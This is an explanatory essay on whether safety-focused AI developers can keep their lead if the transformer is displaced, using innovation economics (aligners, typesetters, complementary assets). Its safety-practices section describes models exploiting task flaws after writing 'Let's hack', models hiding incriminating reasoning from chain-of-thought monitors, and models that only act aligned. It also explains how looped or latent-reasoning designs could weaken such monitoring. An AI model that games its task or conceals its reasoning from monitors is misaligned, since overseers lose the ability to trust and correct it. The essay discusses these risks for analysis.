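# Can safety-focused AI developers keep their lead when the technology changes?

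## The leading developers, their safety practices, and what counts as a change of architecture

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of them justify being among the leaders by arguing that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it had better be a company that takes the dangers seriously. Over several years, these companies have developed safety precautions. They train their models to behave well, test them for dangerous abilities, read the models' written reasoning, study their internal workings, and publish rules for what to do when a model becomes dangerous. Nearly all of this work concerns one neural network design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

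The transformer may not remain the dominant AI design. If another design overtook it, a newcomer could take the lead, or the current leaders could stay ahead but find that some of their safety precautions no longer worked. Either outcome would weaken the case for having safety-minded companies in the lead. How worried to be depends largely on the kind of change, because people use "a new architecture" to mean anything from a modest redesign to a different kind of system.

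### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), share the top places, and their order depends on the test. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, ranks that Anthropic model first of 74, with 65 points on an index that combines nine evaluations. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the same model scored a record 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index, above the previous high of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

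Google does best in rankings based on ordinary users' votes. On the website Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Gemini models took the first three places in Arena's ranking for the third week of November. Meta came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. These votes measure what people like, not what a model can do, and the scores are close, with 1,527 for the leader and 1,503 for Fable.

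Other developers are not far behind. The best Chinese model in the same ranking, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488 points. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A lead of that size is real but small, and it would not take an enormous technical change to erase it. The leading models also have plenty of room to improve. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none reached the standard the group expects of an employee.

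### The argument for being at the frontier

A "safety-focused developer" is a leading developer that gives safety as a reason for being at the frontier and has published practices to match. The term describes stated aims and does not judge the developer's record. Anthropic is the clearest case because it has stated the argument explicitly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) admit that the company occupies "a peculiar position" because it builds AI while believing that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, they would rather see "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave the field to developers who care less about safety.

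Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's fullest explanation of why safety work requires a place at the frontier. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers could not study them in weaker ones, and that certain safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow, and if large models prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models. The constitution adds that commercial success pays for work on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

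Both arguments fail if the company falls well behind. A laboratory two years behind could still do useful research, but it could not examine the most dangerous systems, and its rivals would have little reason to copy it. Even while the lead lasts, both arguments are open to challenge because they depend on powerful AI coming regardless. A critic can reply that each well-meaning company that joins the race helps make that premise true. Anthropic conceded part of this in 2023, when it wrote of the need to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology.

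OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also safety-focused developers, though they fit the category less clearly. Both have published safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's. In a statement reproduced by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company has worked to keep its models' reasoning readable since its first reasoning models.

### How a transformer writes, and why it thinks in text

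A transformer produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The system splits the existing text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on information from earlier positions, and a feedforward module reworks the numbers at each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the stack again to get the next.

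The number of layers limits how much sequential computation the network can do before it outputs a token. During a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so in a model with 22 layers, no chain of operations can run through more than 22 layers, however long the text is. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to output it as a token, which the lower layers process on the next pass. Generating 500 tokens raises the limit to 500 × 22, or 11,000 layers in sequence.

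Developers use this heavily. They train "reasoning models" by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and the models learn to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Raschka gives the example of a model asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The chain of thought is ordinary text, though companies often hide most of it from users.

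*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of all three leading developers, argues that a transformer's chain of thought offers an opportunity for safety. On a hard enough task, the paper argues, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there. The need to write follows from the network's design, so a new architecture could remove it. The writing is readable because the model was trained on human language, and further training could make it unreadable even if the architecture stays the same.

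### Five safety practices

*Training for good behaviour* is the most familiar precaution. Developers show a model examples of the conduct they want and reward answers that come closer to it. Anthropic describes the conduct it wants in its constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses this document directly in training, to generate example data and to rank the model's answers. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that a model could still come out with harmful values, which is one reason the company wants humans to stay able to correct its models.

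*Testing for dangerous capabilities* means finding out, ideally before release, whether a model could do things like help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers give the model tasks and look at what it does, so they need to know little about how it works inside.

In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. This has worked in experiments that Korbak and colleagues cite, where models about to exploit a flaw in their task wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". But monitoring can miss problems, because a model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning in its internal numbers and write only harmless text. A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe if the model could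 have done the task without one. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring as an addition to other safeguards for this reason.

*Mechanistic interpretability* examines those internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The case for it is that training and testing by behaviour alone can fail against a model that merely acts as if it shared its developer's aims. Barez and colleagues write that understanding has lagged behind capability, and that it is unclear whether present methods suffice for the failures that matter most. They list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

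*Safety frameworks* are written policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models past a given threshold only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. It published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, later that year. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. A California law, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company supported the law.

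### Two meanings of "architecture"

AI researchers use "new architecture" to mean a new network design, which covers both the network's parts and how information flows between them. Economists who study innovation use "architecture" more narrowly, to mean how a product's parts fit together but not the parts themselves. Their standard source, *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), examines why established firms sometimes fail to handle changes that look minor.

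Henderson and Clark explain the idea with a room fan. The fan has components, including a blade, a motor, a guard and a control system, and an architecture, which is how those components work together to move air. Its maker needs component knowledge, such as how to build a good motor, and architectural knowledge, such as how a bigger motor will affect the blade, the noise and the airflow. An innovation can preserve or upset either kind of knowledge, which gives four types of innovation.

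| | The core ideas behind the parts stay | The core ideas behind the parts change |
|---|---|---|
| **The links between parts stay** | *Incremental*: a better blade or a stronger motor for a ceiling fan | *Modular*: a digital dialling device in place of an analogue one in a telephone |
| **The links between parts change** | *Architectural*: a portable fan | *Radical*: central air conditioning |

(The modular example is a telephone because Henderson and Clark give no fan example for that case.) A firm that makes large ceiling fans, with hidden motors insulated against noise, already understands nearly every part of a portable fan. But a portable fan's motor sits in the room beside the blade, and in a small machine size, weight and airflow affect one another in new ways. Central air conditioning requires compressors and refrigerants, which belong to other technical disciplines, so no fan maker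 could miss the change. The portable fan is more dangerous to an established firm because most of what the firm knows still applies, and the part that no longer does is hidden in its routines.

So a new architecture in the AI sense may or may not be an architectural innovation in the economic sense, depending largely on what counts as the product. Henderson and Clark had in mind manufactured goods sold to end users. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent could be the network alone, with attention and the feedforward module as its parts, or the whole service, made up of the training data, the training process, the network, the chips that run it and the systems that monitor it. If a company replaced the network and left everything else in place, AI researchers would say it had adopted a new architecture, but the change would count as modular in Henderson and Clark's table, like the digital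 telephone.

### The candidate changes

The most modest candidate is the *looped transformer*, which runs text through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that Raschka describes, runs each token through its 22 layers twice. This gives it the computation of 44 layers, but it stores the weights (the numbers it learned in training) for only 22. The extra computation still costs money. But in a comparison that held computing cost, size and memory roughly equal, a September 2026 paper on a looped design called SMELT estimated that it needs about 7 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same quality of prediction. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, released a looped transformer with open weights in November 2026, according to a notice on the page of Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).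 The model is small and scores 20 on the index where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

*Latent reasoning* is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and never writes out as text. Looping is one way to get more of it. Another is to feed the network's final internal state directly into the computation of the next token, so that results from the top layers reach the lower layers without being turned into words. Looping and latent reasoning overlap but are not the same, since a looped transformer can still write an ordinary chain of thought.

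*Text diffusion* models start with a passage of blanks or noise and refine all of it over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. *State-space models* still write from left to right, but they replace attention, which gives a model access to all the earlier text, with a running summary of fixed size that they update with each token.

The remaining candidates concern how a system learns more than how its layers connect. With *continual learning*, a model would keep updating its weights from experience after release, whereas today's models mostly stay fixed once training ends. *World models* learn, often from video, to predict how an environment will change, for example in response to actions. A system can then plan by testing possible actions against those predictions. The aim of *learning from far less data* is to match the ability of present models using a small fraction of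 the text, as children do with language. Nobody has yet shown which design, if any, would achieve this.

In the next table, each change is classified by treating the network as the product. The exception is continual learning, which makes sense only as a change to the wider system of training and release.

| Candidate | Tentative place | Why one might place it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformers | Architectural: the same layers in a new arrangement | For the company's wider business the change is incremental, since the data, the chips and the customers stay the same |
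| Latent reasoning | Architectural: internal results reach later steps by a new route | A little more of it is only a deeper transformer; a model that stopped writing its reasoning altogether would be closer to radical |
| Text diffusion | Architectural: it often keeps transformer layers and changes the order of writing | Producing one token after another is arguably a core idea of the present design, which would make this radical |
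| State-space models | Modular: a substitute for attention inside a familiar stack | Designs that mix the substitute with ordinary attention look incremental |
| Continual learning | Architectural: it joins training and use, which are now separate stages | A model that only keeps notes between tasks would be an incremental version; a new method of learning could be radical |
| World models | Radical: a different thing to predict and a different way to plan | Many world models have transformers inside them |
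| Learning from far less data | Radical, with low confidence | The phrase names a result, and better training recipes for transformers might deliver it incrementally |

Henderson and Clark's framework allows for cases that don't fit neatly into one of its four categories. They called their distinctions "matters of degree" and meant the table to suggest that one innovation may be more architectural or less radical than another.

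A safety team might rank the candidate architecture changes differently from a sales department. Customers may never notice that a model has started to loop through its layers. But the change matters to anyone who relies on reading the chain of thought, because the second pass through Nanbeige's layers doubles the sequential work the model can do before it has to write anything down.

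## The case that new entrants will take the lead

In some industries, established firms have lost the lead several times in a row, even though an established firm usually has more money, engineers and experience than a start-up and has often known about a new design before anyone else. Economists have two explanations, one based on what such a firm knows and the other on what it has to lose. The companies now trying to overtake Anthropic, OpenAI and Google add the technical argument that the present route to better AI is mistaken or wasteful.

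### How experience with one design gets in the way of the next

Henderson and Clark begin with the early years of a technology, before anyone has settled what the product should look like. Early car makers tried petrol, electric and steam engines, and some of their cars had tillers instead of steering wheels. A firm at that stage has to learn about many parts and many ways of combining them. Then the industry settles on one arrangement, the *dominant design*, which in cars included a petrol engine that drove the wheels through a transmission. After that, engineers no longer reconsidered whether to use a petrol engine for each new model. Firms competed by improving the parts and stopped studying other arrangements.

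A firm's knowledge of how the parts fit together then becomes part of its routines. Some of it shapes communication channels. At a fan company, the motor and blade groups report to the same supervisor and meet every week because those two parts have to match. Some of it shapes information filters. The people who design the controls learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but can ignore what it is made of. The rest becomes habit. Engineers who want a quieter fan first check how the motor is mounted in its housing, because that has worked before.

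These routines save time, and people soon follow them without thinking. Engineers keep up their knowledge of the separate parts because they work on those parts every day, but they have little reason to revisit how the parts fit together. One car maker discovered this in the 1970s, when it tried a thinner, stronger steel for a bonnet. Its engineers followed their usual methods, and in tests the bonnet shook along with the engine. Those methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody at the company could quite explain why.

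When a new arrangement appears, the firm tends to mistake it for a small improvement because the parts look familiar. The motor and blade groups keep holding their weekly meeting, and they may not realize they have been discussing the wrong things until a product fails. Aircraft makers knew they would have to learn about jet engines, but they missed how a jet engine would change the interaction between the engine and the rest of the plane. This oversight helped Boeing rise to the top of the industry.

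Even after an established firm recognises the change, it has to return to open-ended searching after years of refinement and work out which of its habits still apply. It is tempted to patch its old routines because that is easier than building new ones. An entrant also has to learn the new arrangement, but it has no old habits to unlearn and can organise its staff around the new design from the start.

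At a leading AI developer, the equivalent routines would include the boundaries between teams, the tests used to judge whether an experiment has worked, and the engineers' habits for rescuing a failing training run. If a researcher there tries out a new kind of network on software and settings that colleagues have spent years tuning for transformers, the network may score badly for that reason alone, and the company may drop it. Outsiders cannot see how often this happens.

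### Copiers, radios and chip-making machines

Xerox invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out copiers that were much smaller and more reliable but needed little new science or engineering. Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time.

A company can own the technology behind a new product and still lose to a newcomer that licenses it. In the mid-1950s, RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. RCA was good at every technology the radio needed, but the product looked inferior to what it already sold, and the company saw little reason to continue. Sony, then small and fairly new, used the transistor radio to enter the American market. For years Sony made its radios with technology licensed from RCA, and RCA still struggled to match them.

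Henderson and Clark use these two stories as illustrations. Their own evidence comes from a two-year study of the firms that made photolithographic aligners, machines that help to print circuits on silicon. An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, which transfers the pattern to the wafer. Henderson and Clark collected the research costs and sales revenue of every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including, where they could, the senior design engineer on each project. They then asked the people they had interviewed, and others who knew each firm, to correct their history of it.

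Over those years the industry changed how the parts of its machines were arranged four times, while the basic technology of the light source, lens, alignment system and mechanical holder stayed much the same. The next table shows shares of total inflation-adjusted sales through 1986 for each new generation of machine.

| New generation | Most successful maker | A leading maker of the previous generation |
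|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligners | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligners | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

In nearly every case, the older firms invested heavily in the next generation of machines and got little for it. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual parts of the rival stepper would improve. But they failed to see how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would work together, and that combination gave the stepper its advantage.

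Two of the generations in the table overlapped. Perkin-Elmer entered the industry with its scanner in 1974 and soon became the largest firm, but customers did not widely adopt proximity aligners until the late 1970s. The figure for Nikon covers only its machine's first years. Even so, no firm that did well in one generation led the next.

### Kasper's copy

Kasper Instruments, founded in 1968, is an example of this mechanism. By 1973 it was small but profitable and supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask directly against the wafer. Its share of all contact aligner sales up to 1986 was only 17 per cent. In five years, its skilled designers had cut the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns to five.

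Contact between the mask and the wafer can damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a small gap between them. Kasper was the first to sell a machine that could do this, in 1973. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards had the feature, but customers rarely used it.

Kasper's trouble came from the mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, this mechanism separates them only while the operator lines them up. They touch during the exposure, which keeps them parallel, so the mechanism hardly affects the result. In a proximity aligner, they don't touch during the exposure, so the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer. Its ability to do this depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own quality. Kasper treated the new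 aligner as a routine extension of its product line and modified the old mechanism only slightly.

When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' wafer processing. Such errors had caused most of the trouble with its contact aligners, and the company assumed that its gap mechanism was good enough. Then Canon introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism. A Kasper team evaluated it by the standards they used for their own machines and judged it "merely a copy" of a Kasper. They overlooked the redesigned mechanism because that part had not been important in their experience. Kasper's sales fell steadily until it left the industry in 1981. Years later, GCA made the same judgment about the Nikon stepper that was about to displace it.

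Henderson and Clark also attribute Kasper's failure to trouble designing an automatic alignment system and running a high-volume factory, and to several changes in top management in the late 1970s. But the episode matches the theory closely, and it suggests watching for a leading AI developer that tests a rival's design on its own benchmarks and concludes that it already has something equivalent.

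### What an incumbent has to lose

An established firm might understand a new design and still choose not to develop it. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from its present product and could earn 12 from a new one that replaces it. Switching would add only 2, because the company would lose the 10 it already earns. An entrant that develops the same product and takes over the market gains the full 12. If the research costs the equivalent of 5 a year, only the entrant will pay for it.

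Kenneth Arrow published this argument in 1962, and economists now call the incumbent's disadvantage the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) explains that Arrow assumed a monopolist that nobody else threatens and an inventor with a perfect and permanent right to the invention. The gap between 2 and 12 also depends on the innovation being what Arrow called *drastic*, which means it is so much better that the old product no longer limits what the innovator can charge.

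In practice, a rival may innovate first. If the probability that a rival does so and wipes out the old product is *p*, an incumbent that stands still can expect to earn only 10 × (1 − *p*). Its gain from getting the new product is then 12 − 10 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + 10*p*. This gain is 2 if no rival can succeed, 7 if the odds are even, and 12 if a rival is certain to succeed. The incumbent therefore has less to gain than the entrant unless a rival is certain to succeed, in which case they gain the same amount.

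Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model applies this reasoning to a research race between firms. Each firm chooses how much to spend, and spending more raises its chance of making the discovery in any given month but never guarantees success. Gilbert reports that in her model the incumbent invests less than its challenger when the innovation is drastic. The challenger is therefore more likely to win, even though the incumbent has made no mistake.

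The result depends on its assumptions. In Reinganum's race, a laboratory with ten years of experience is no closer to the discovery than a new one. Gilbert also describes an opposite result that he and David Newbery published in 1982, for innovations that leave the old product worth selling. Suppose that an entrant with the new product would earn 6, and that competition would reduce the incumbent's earnings to 4. If the incumbent develops the product first, it keeps the whole market and earns 12. The incumbent therefore gains 8 by winning, while the entrant would gain 6, so the incumbent will spend more. In their model the higher spender always wins, which overstates how reliably spending leads to discoveries.

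The leading AI developers have a stronger reason to innovate than Arrow's monopolist because each has at least two close rivals that could adopt a new design first, which raises *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the incumbent in the example gains 10 by innovating, nearly as much as the entrant. Fear of undercutting its own products therefore probably won't stop a leading developer from adopting a design that it recognises as better.

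Evidence on which explanation matters more varies by industry. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested both on the aligner makers. The established firms invested more than entrants in incremental improvements, as the incentive theory predicts. But when they pursued what the paper calls radical innovation, their research was also significantly less productive than the entrants'. Incentives alone cannot explain the lower productivity, since a firm with little to gain would spend less but should not get less for each dollar.

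Incentives mattered more in hard disk drives. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) fitted a model of competition to data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms innovated less than entrants, despite having a substantial cost advantage and good reason to move first. Their reluctance to compete with their own products explains at least 57 per cent of the gap.

### What the entrants think is wrong with the present route

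People who expect newcomers to win in AI can point to the last big change, the transformer. Google's researchers invented it, but newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic led in turning it into products. A standard remedy in this literature is for a large firm to put risky new work in a separate unit, away from the demands of its main business. Google's AI laboratories already had considerable independence, but that was not enough to put the company in front at the time.

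Several founders now think the leading developers have committed to the wrong method. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. He argues that text contains too little of what a person or animal knows about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, at about two megabytes a second. The text used to train a large language model amounts to about as much data, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

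A system trained to predict video pixel by pixel would waste most of its computation on details nobody can predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. LeCun proposes training one network to compress each scene into a short summary of what matters, and another to predict the next summary. The system would then choose the actions whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

LeCun has also argued that writing one token after another makes mistakes accumulate. If each token has a small, independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and under 1 per cent for 5,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption has not held up, because reasoning models go back and correct errors. They now complete long tasks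 that would be almost impossible if the formula held. The argument about physical experience does not depend on this one.

Flapping Airplanes, a start-up founded by Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, wants to find a way to train AI models on far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Developers that publish their figures have trained large models on more than ten trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as much. The human brain shows that learning from far less is possible, though the company does not plan to copy the brain in detail. Such a method could save a great deal of computing, and it would help most in fields such as robotics, where nobody has trillions of examples.

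Inception, founded by the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon, sells text diffusion models and argues that transformers are slow. A transformer needs 500 consecutive passes to write 500 tokens, while a diffusion model might need only a few dozen rounds. Each round involves more arithmetic, but modern chips can do it efficiently in parallel.

David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence on another criticism, that a system trained on human writing is limited by what people already know. He wants systems to learn mainly from their own trial and error. A successor to AlphaGo, AlphaZero, learned to beat the best existing Go programs by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

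These are bets, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still lead with the methods that the founders criticise. The four bets also do not fit the Kasper story equally well. Nobody at a leading developer could mistake LeCun's world models for a slightly modified chatbot, just as no fan maker could miss central air conditioning. The leaders' old skills might be of little use, but the leaders would have had a warning. It is easier for a company to dismiss a model that writes text in a different order, or connects familiar layers in a new way, as something it already does.

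### Does the critique of disruption theory apply here?

Many people know this subject through Clayton Christensen, whose 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* made "disruption" a business term. His theory differs from Henderson and Clark's. In Christensen's account, good companies keep improving their products for their best customers until the products do more than most people need. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper to customers whom the leaders neglect, improves it, and eventually takes the main market. The leaders could have responded, but their way of choosing projects favours their best customers.

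The theory has done badly in the most thorough check of its own examples. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), King and Baatartogtokh asked at least one industry expert about each of 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel. The answers supported Christensen's account of steadily improving incumbents in 53 cases, but his claim that products had exceeded customers' needs in only 17. Incumbents had been able to respond in 47 cases, and they floundered in 48. Seven cases, or 9 per cent, had all four features. The scoring was lenient, because when experts on a case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured Christensen.

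Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman criticised the study in the same journal, in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are few for 77 industries. *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), on the economics blog Digitopoly, describes the study's reading of Christensen as very literal. These are fair objections to the 9 per cent figure, but they give less support to the idea that products come to exceed customers' needs, which failed to hold in more than three-quarters of the cases.

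Henderson and Clark's theory concerns what engineers know about a design, so it works the same way whether customers have too much performance or too little. The aligner makers also did not lose to cheap, inferior machines. *The Other Disruption* (2017) points out that prices stayed stable through all four waves, and Canon beat Kasper with a machine that did the same job better.

In 30 of the 77 cases, experts disputed that the incumbents had been capable of responding. This finding counts against Christensen but gives some support to Henderson and Clark. Their theory is a version of what scholars had mostly argued before Christensen, that firms fail when their skills become obsolete. The support is limited because some of these incumbents faced legal barriers. American law schools, for example, risked their accreditation if they taught too many hours online.

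The critique does apply to Henderson and Clark's choice of cases. Christensen picked examples that seemed to fit his theory. Henderson and Clark chose the aligner industry partly because it offered several instances of what they wanted to study, so the fact that entrants won all four times can't be used to estimate how often entrants win. The industry also consisted of fairly small firms in a fast-moving field, and Henderson and Clark themselves call for research on whether the idea holds elsewhere.

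An explanation that fits past failures may still predict future ones badly. King and Baatartogtokh recall that in 1995 Christensen and a co-author warned disk drive makers not to neglect the new 1.8-inch drives. When a marketing executive at one of those firms disagreed in print, Christensen and his co-author replied that he was making the mistake they had described. He was right, and by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more. According to the same study, Xerox's managers had not entirely neglected small copiers, but they seem to have misjudged the value of Canon's dry toner, which cut the cost of servicing the machines. Henderson and Clark would expect such a failure of recognition, but this one concerned a single component at least as much as how the components fit together.

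King and Baatartogtokh also offer an explanation for entrants' success that doesn't depend on incumbents failing to see the change coming. In at least 30 per cent of the 77 cases, new infrastructure or a changing population opened up many opportunities at once, and firms of every kind pursued them. Established firms often chose well, but there were few of them, so the newcomers could collectively try more ideas. Suppose that ten AI start-ups each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a better method, and that three leading developers each have a 10 per cent chance. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one start-up succeeds is about 40 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for at least one leader. The start-ups' advantage shrinks if they all back similar ideas, but AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes, Inception and Ineffable Intelligence are backing quite different ones.

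## The case that the leading developers will absorb the change

A start-up could find the better design first and still see an established company earn most of the money from it. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE, a later entrant whose equipment and repair service hospitals already trusted. In 1986 the economist David Teece gave a general explanation for such cases, which is the basis for the view that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would remain strong after a change of architecture.

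### Why the inventor often earns less than the follower

Most inventions need someone to manufacture, sell and maintain them. Teece called the resources for doing so *complementary assets*. Some are *generic*, such as general-purpose factory equipment, which anyone can buy or hire at a competitive price. Others are *specialised* assets, which fit a particular kind of product, take years to build and have few substitutes. If rivals can copy an invention, and only established firms have the specialised assets needed to sell it, the inventor has to make a deal with those firms or lose to them.

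*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) tested this idea on 26 years of data from four industries. In each one, a new technology made much of the established firms' research skill obsolete. The makers of personal computers could sell through ordinary shops, and mini-mills, which make steel from scrap, could sell through independent resellers, so the established firms' sales forces gave those firms no advantage. Mini-mills went from nothing to half of American steel sales in 30 years. But biotechnology start-ups needed the drug companies' sales staff and experience of clinical trials. Genentech developed the first genetically engineered insulin, but Eli Lilly took it through trials and distributed it. New mobile phone companies also relied on the old telephone companies' switching networks.

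The results broadly fitted Teece's theory. After the technology changed, established firms as a group did worse in computers and steel, and better in drugs and telecommunications. They also made far more alliances where they held specialised assets, averaging 78 a year in drugs and 53 in telecommunications, against five in computers and six in steel. However, the study covered only four industries, and Rothaermel and Hill sorted them into the two groups after the changes had happened.

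### Typesetting from 1886 to 1990

The best-known case of survival comes from typesetting machines, which arranged text for printing. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas 1997) follows their makers for a century. Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype of 1886 cast type from molten metal as an operator typed on a keyboard. His company, along with Intertype and Monotype, dominated the trade for about 60 years. Machines then began to form letters photographically in 1949, with a cathode ray tube in 1965 and with a laser in 1976. Each of these three changes called for new skills, as the controls went from mechanical parts to electronics and finally to software.

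According to Study Smart's *Tripsas (1997)*, a set of student notes on the paper, newcomers displaced the established firms in only one of the three changes, even though the established firms' machines were significantly slower in all three generations. The notes attribute this slowness to engineers who kept to the arrangement of the previous generation. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, quote Tripsas's finding, from interviews with managers and engineers, that established firms invested at least as much in the new technology as entrants did. So the established firms had the same problem that Henderson and Clark found among aligner makers, but they kept their position in two cases out of three.

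Established typesetter makers survived changes in technology because of their fonts. Of the three complementary assets Tripsas examined, only the font libraries kept their value. The firms' specialised factories suited only one generation of machine, and their sales and service networks mattered less as ordinary offices began to buy typesetters. But newspapers and publishers depended on particular fonts for their look, and a customer who wanted Helvetica had to get it from Mergenthaler, whatever technology the typesetter used.

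All three old firms owned fonts, but some did better than others. *The Other Disruption* attributes the difference to how they used the time their fonts gave them. Intertype was the first to market with a photographic machine, which it made by adding the new technology to its existing design. Mergenthaler failed at its first attempt, started again, hired people who knew the new technology and had them work closely with an existing team. It took ten years to release its first photographic machine, but it still had its customers when it did.

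Ten years is a long time to ask of AI customers, who can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Surviving a change is also easier than leading through it. According to the same article, Canon was the only aligner maker that stayed competitive through every change, usually a few years late, with teams that had experience of several generations of machine. But it led in only one of the four generations. A company in that position can be a sound business, but it could not claim to be studying the most dangerous systems before anyone else, which is the main argument for having safety-focused developers at the frontier.

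### What the leading developers own

In their 2024 paper *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They predicted that a few companies would control these models and that most newcomers would have to build applications on top of them, as app makers do on smartphones.

They did not expect patents or secrecy to keep newcomers out for long. Google published the transformer, software ideas are hard to patent, and engineers take what they know to their next employer. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked a week after the company began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30 per cent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or models derived from it. But customers went on adopting the closed models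 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that access to a good model was not enough to compete with those companies.

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the real barrier is six complementary assets. The last column of the table adds a tentative judgement of how each would fare if the architecture changed.

| Asset | Why it favours established developers | Would it keep its value? |
|---|---|---|
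| Computing facilities | Chips, networks and the software that joins them are expensive to assemble | Largely, if the new design runs well on the same chips |
| Systems for running models | Serving many users reliably is a large and costly operation | The data centres would, but software tuned for transformers would need rewriting |
| Safety and governance | Tested procedures win the trust of regulators and the public | Staff and policies would; methods tied to the transformer might not |
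| Benchmarks | Large, representative tests take money and outside experts to build | Mostly, though old tests may undervalue a new kind of system |
| Training data | Much useful data is private, and licences and lawyers cost money | Yes for models that learn from text, less for those that learn from video or from very little data |
| Feedback from users | More users supply more corrections, which improve the model and attract more users | Yes, if the new product serves the same people |

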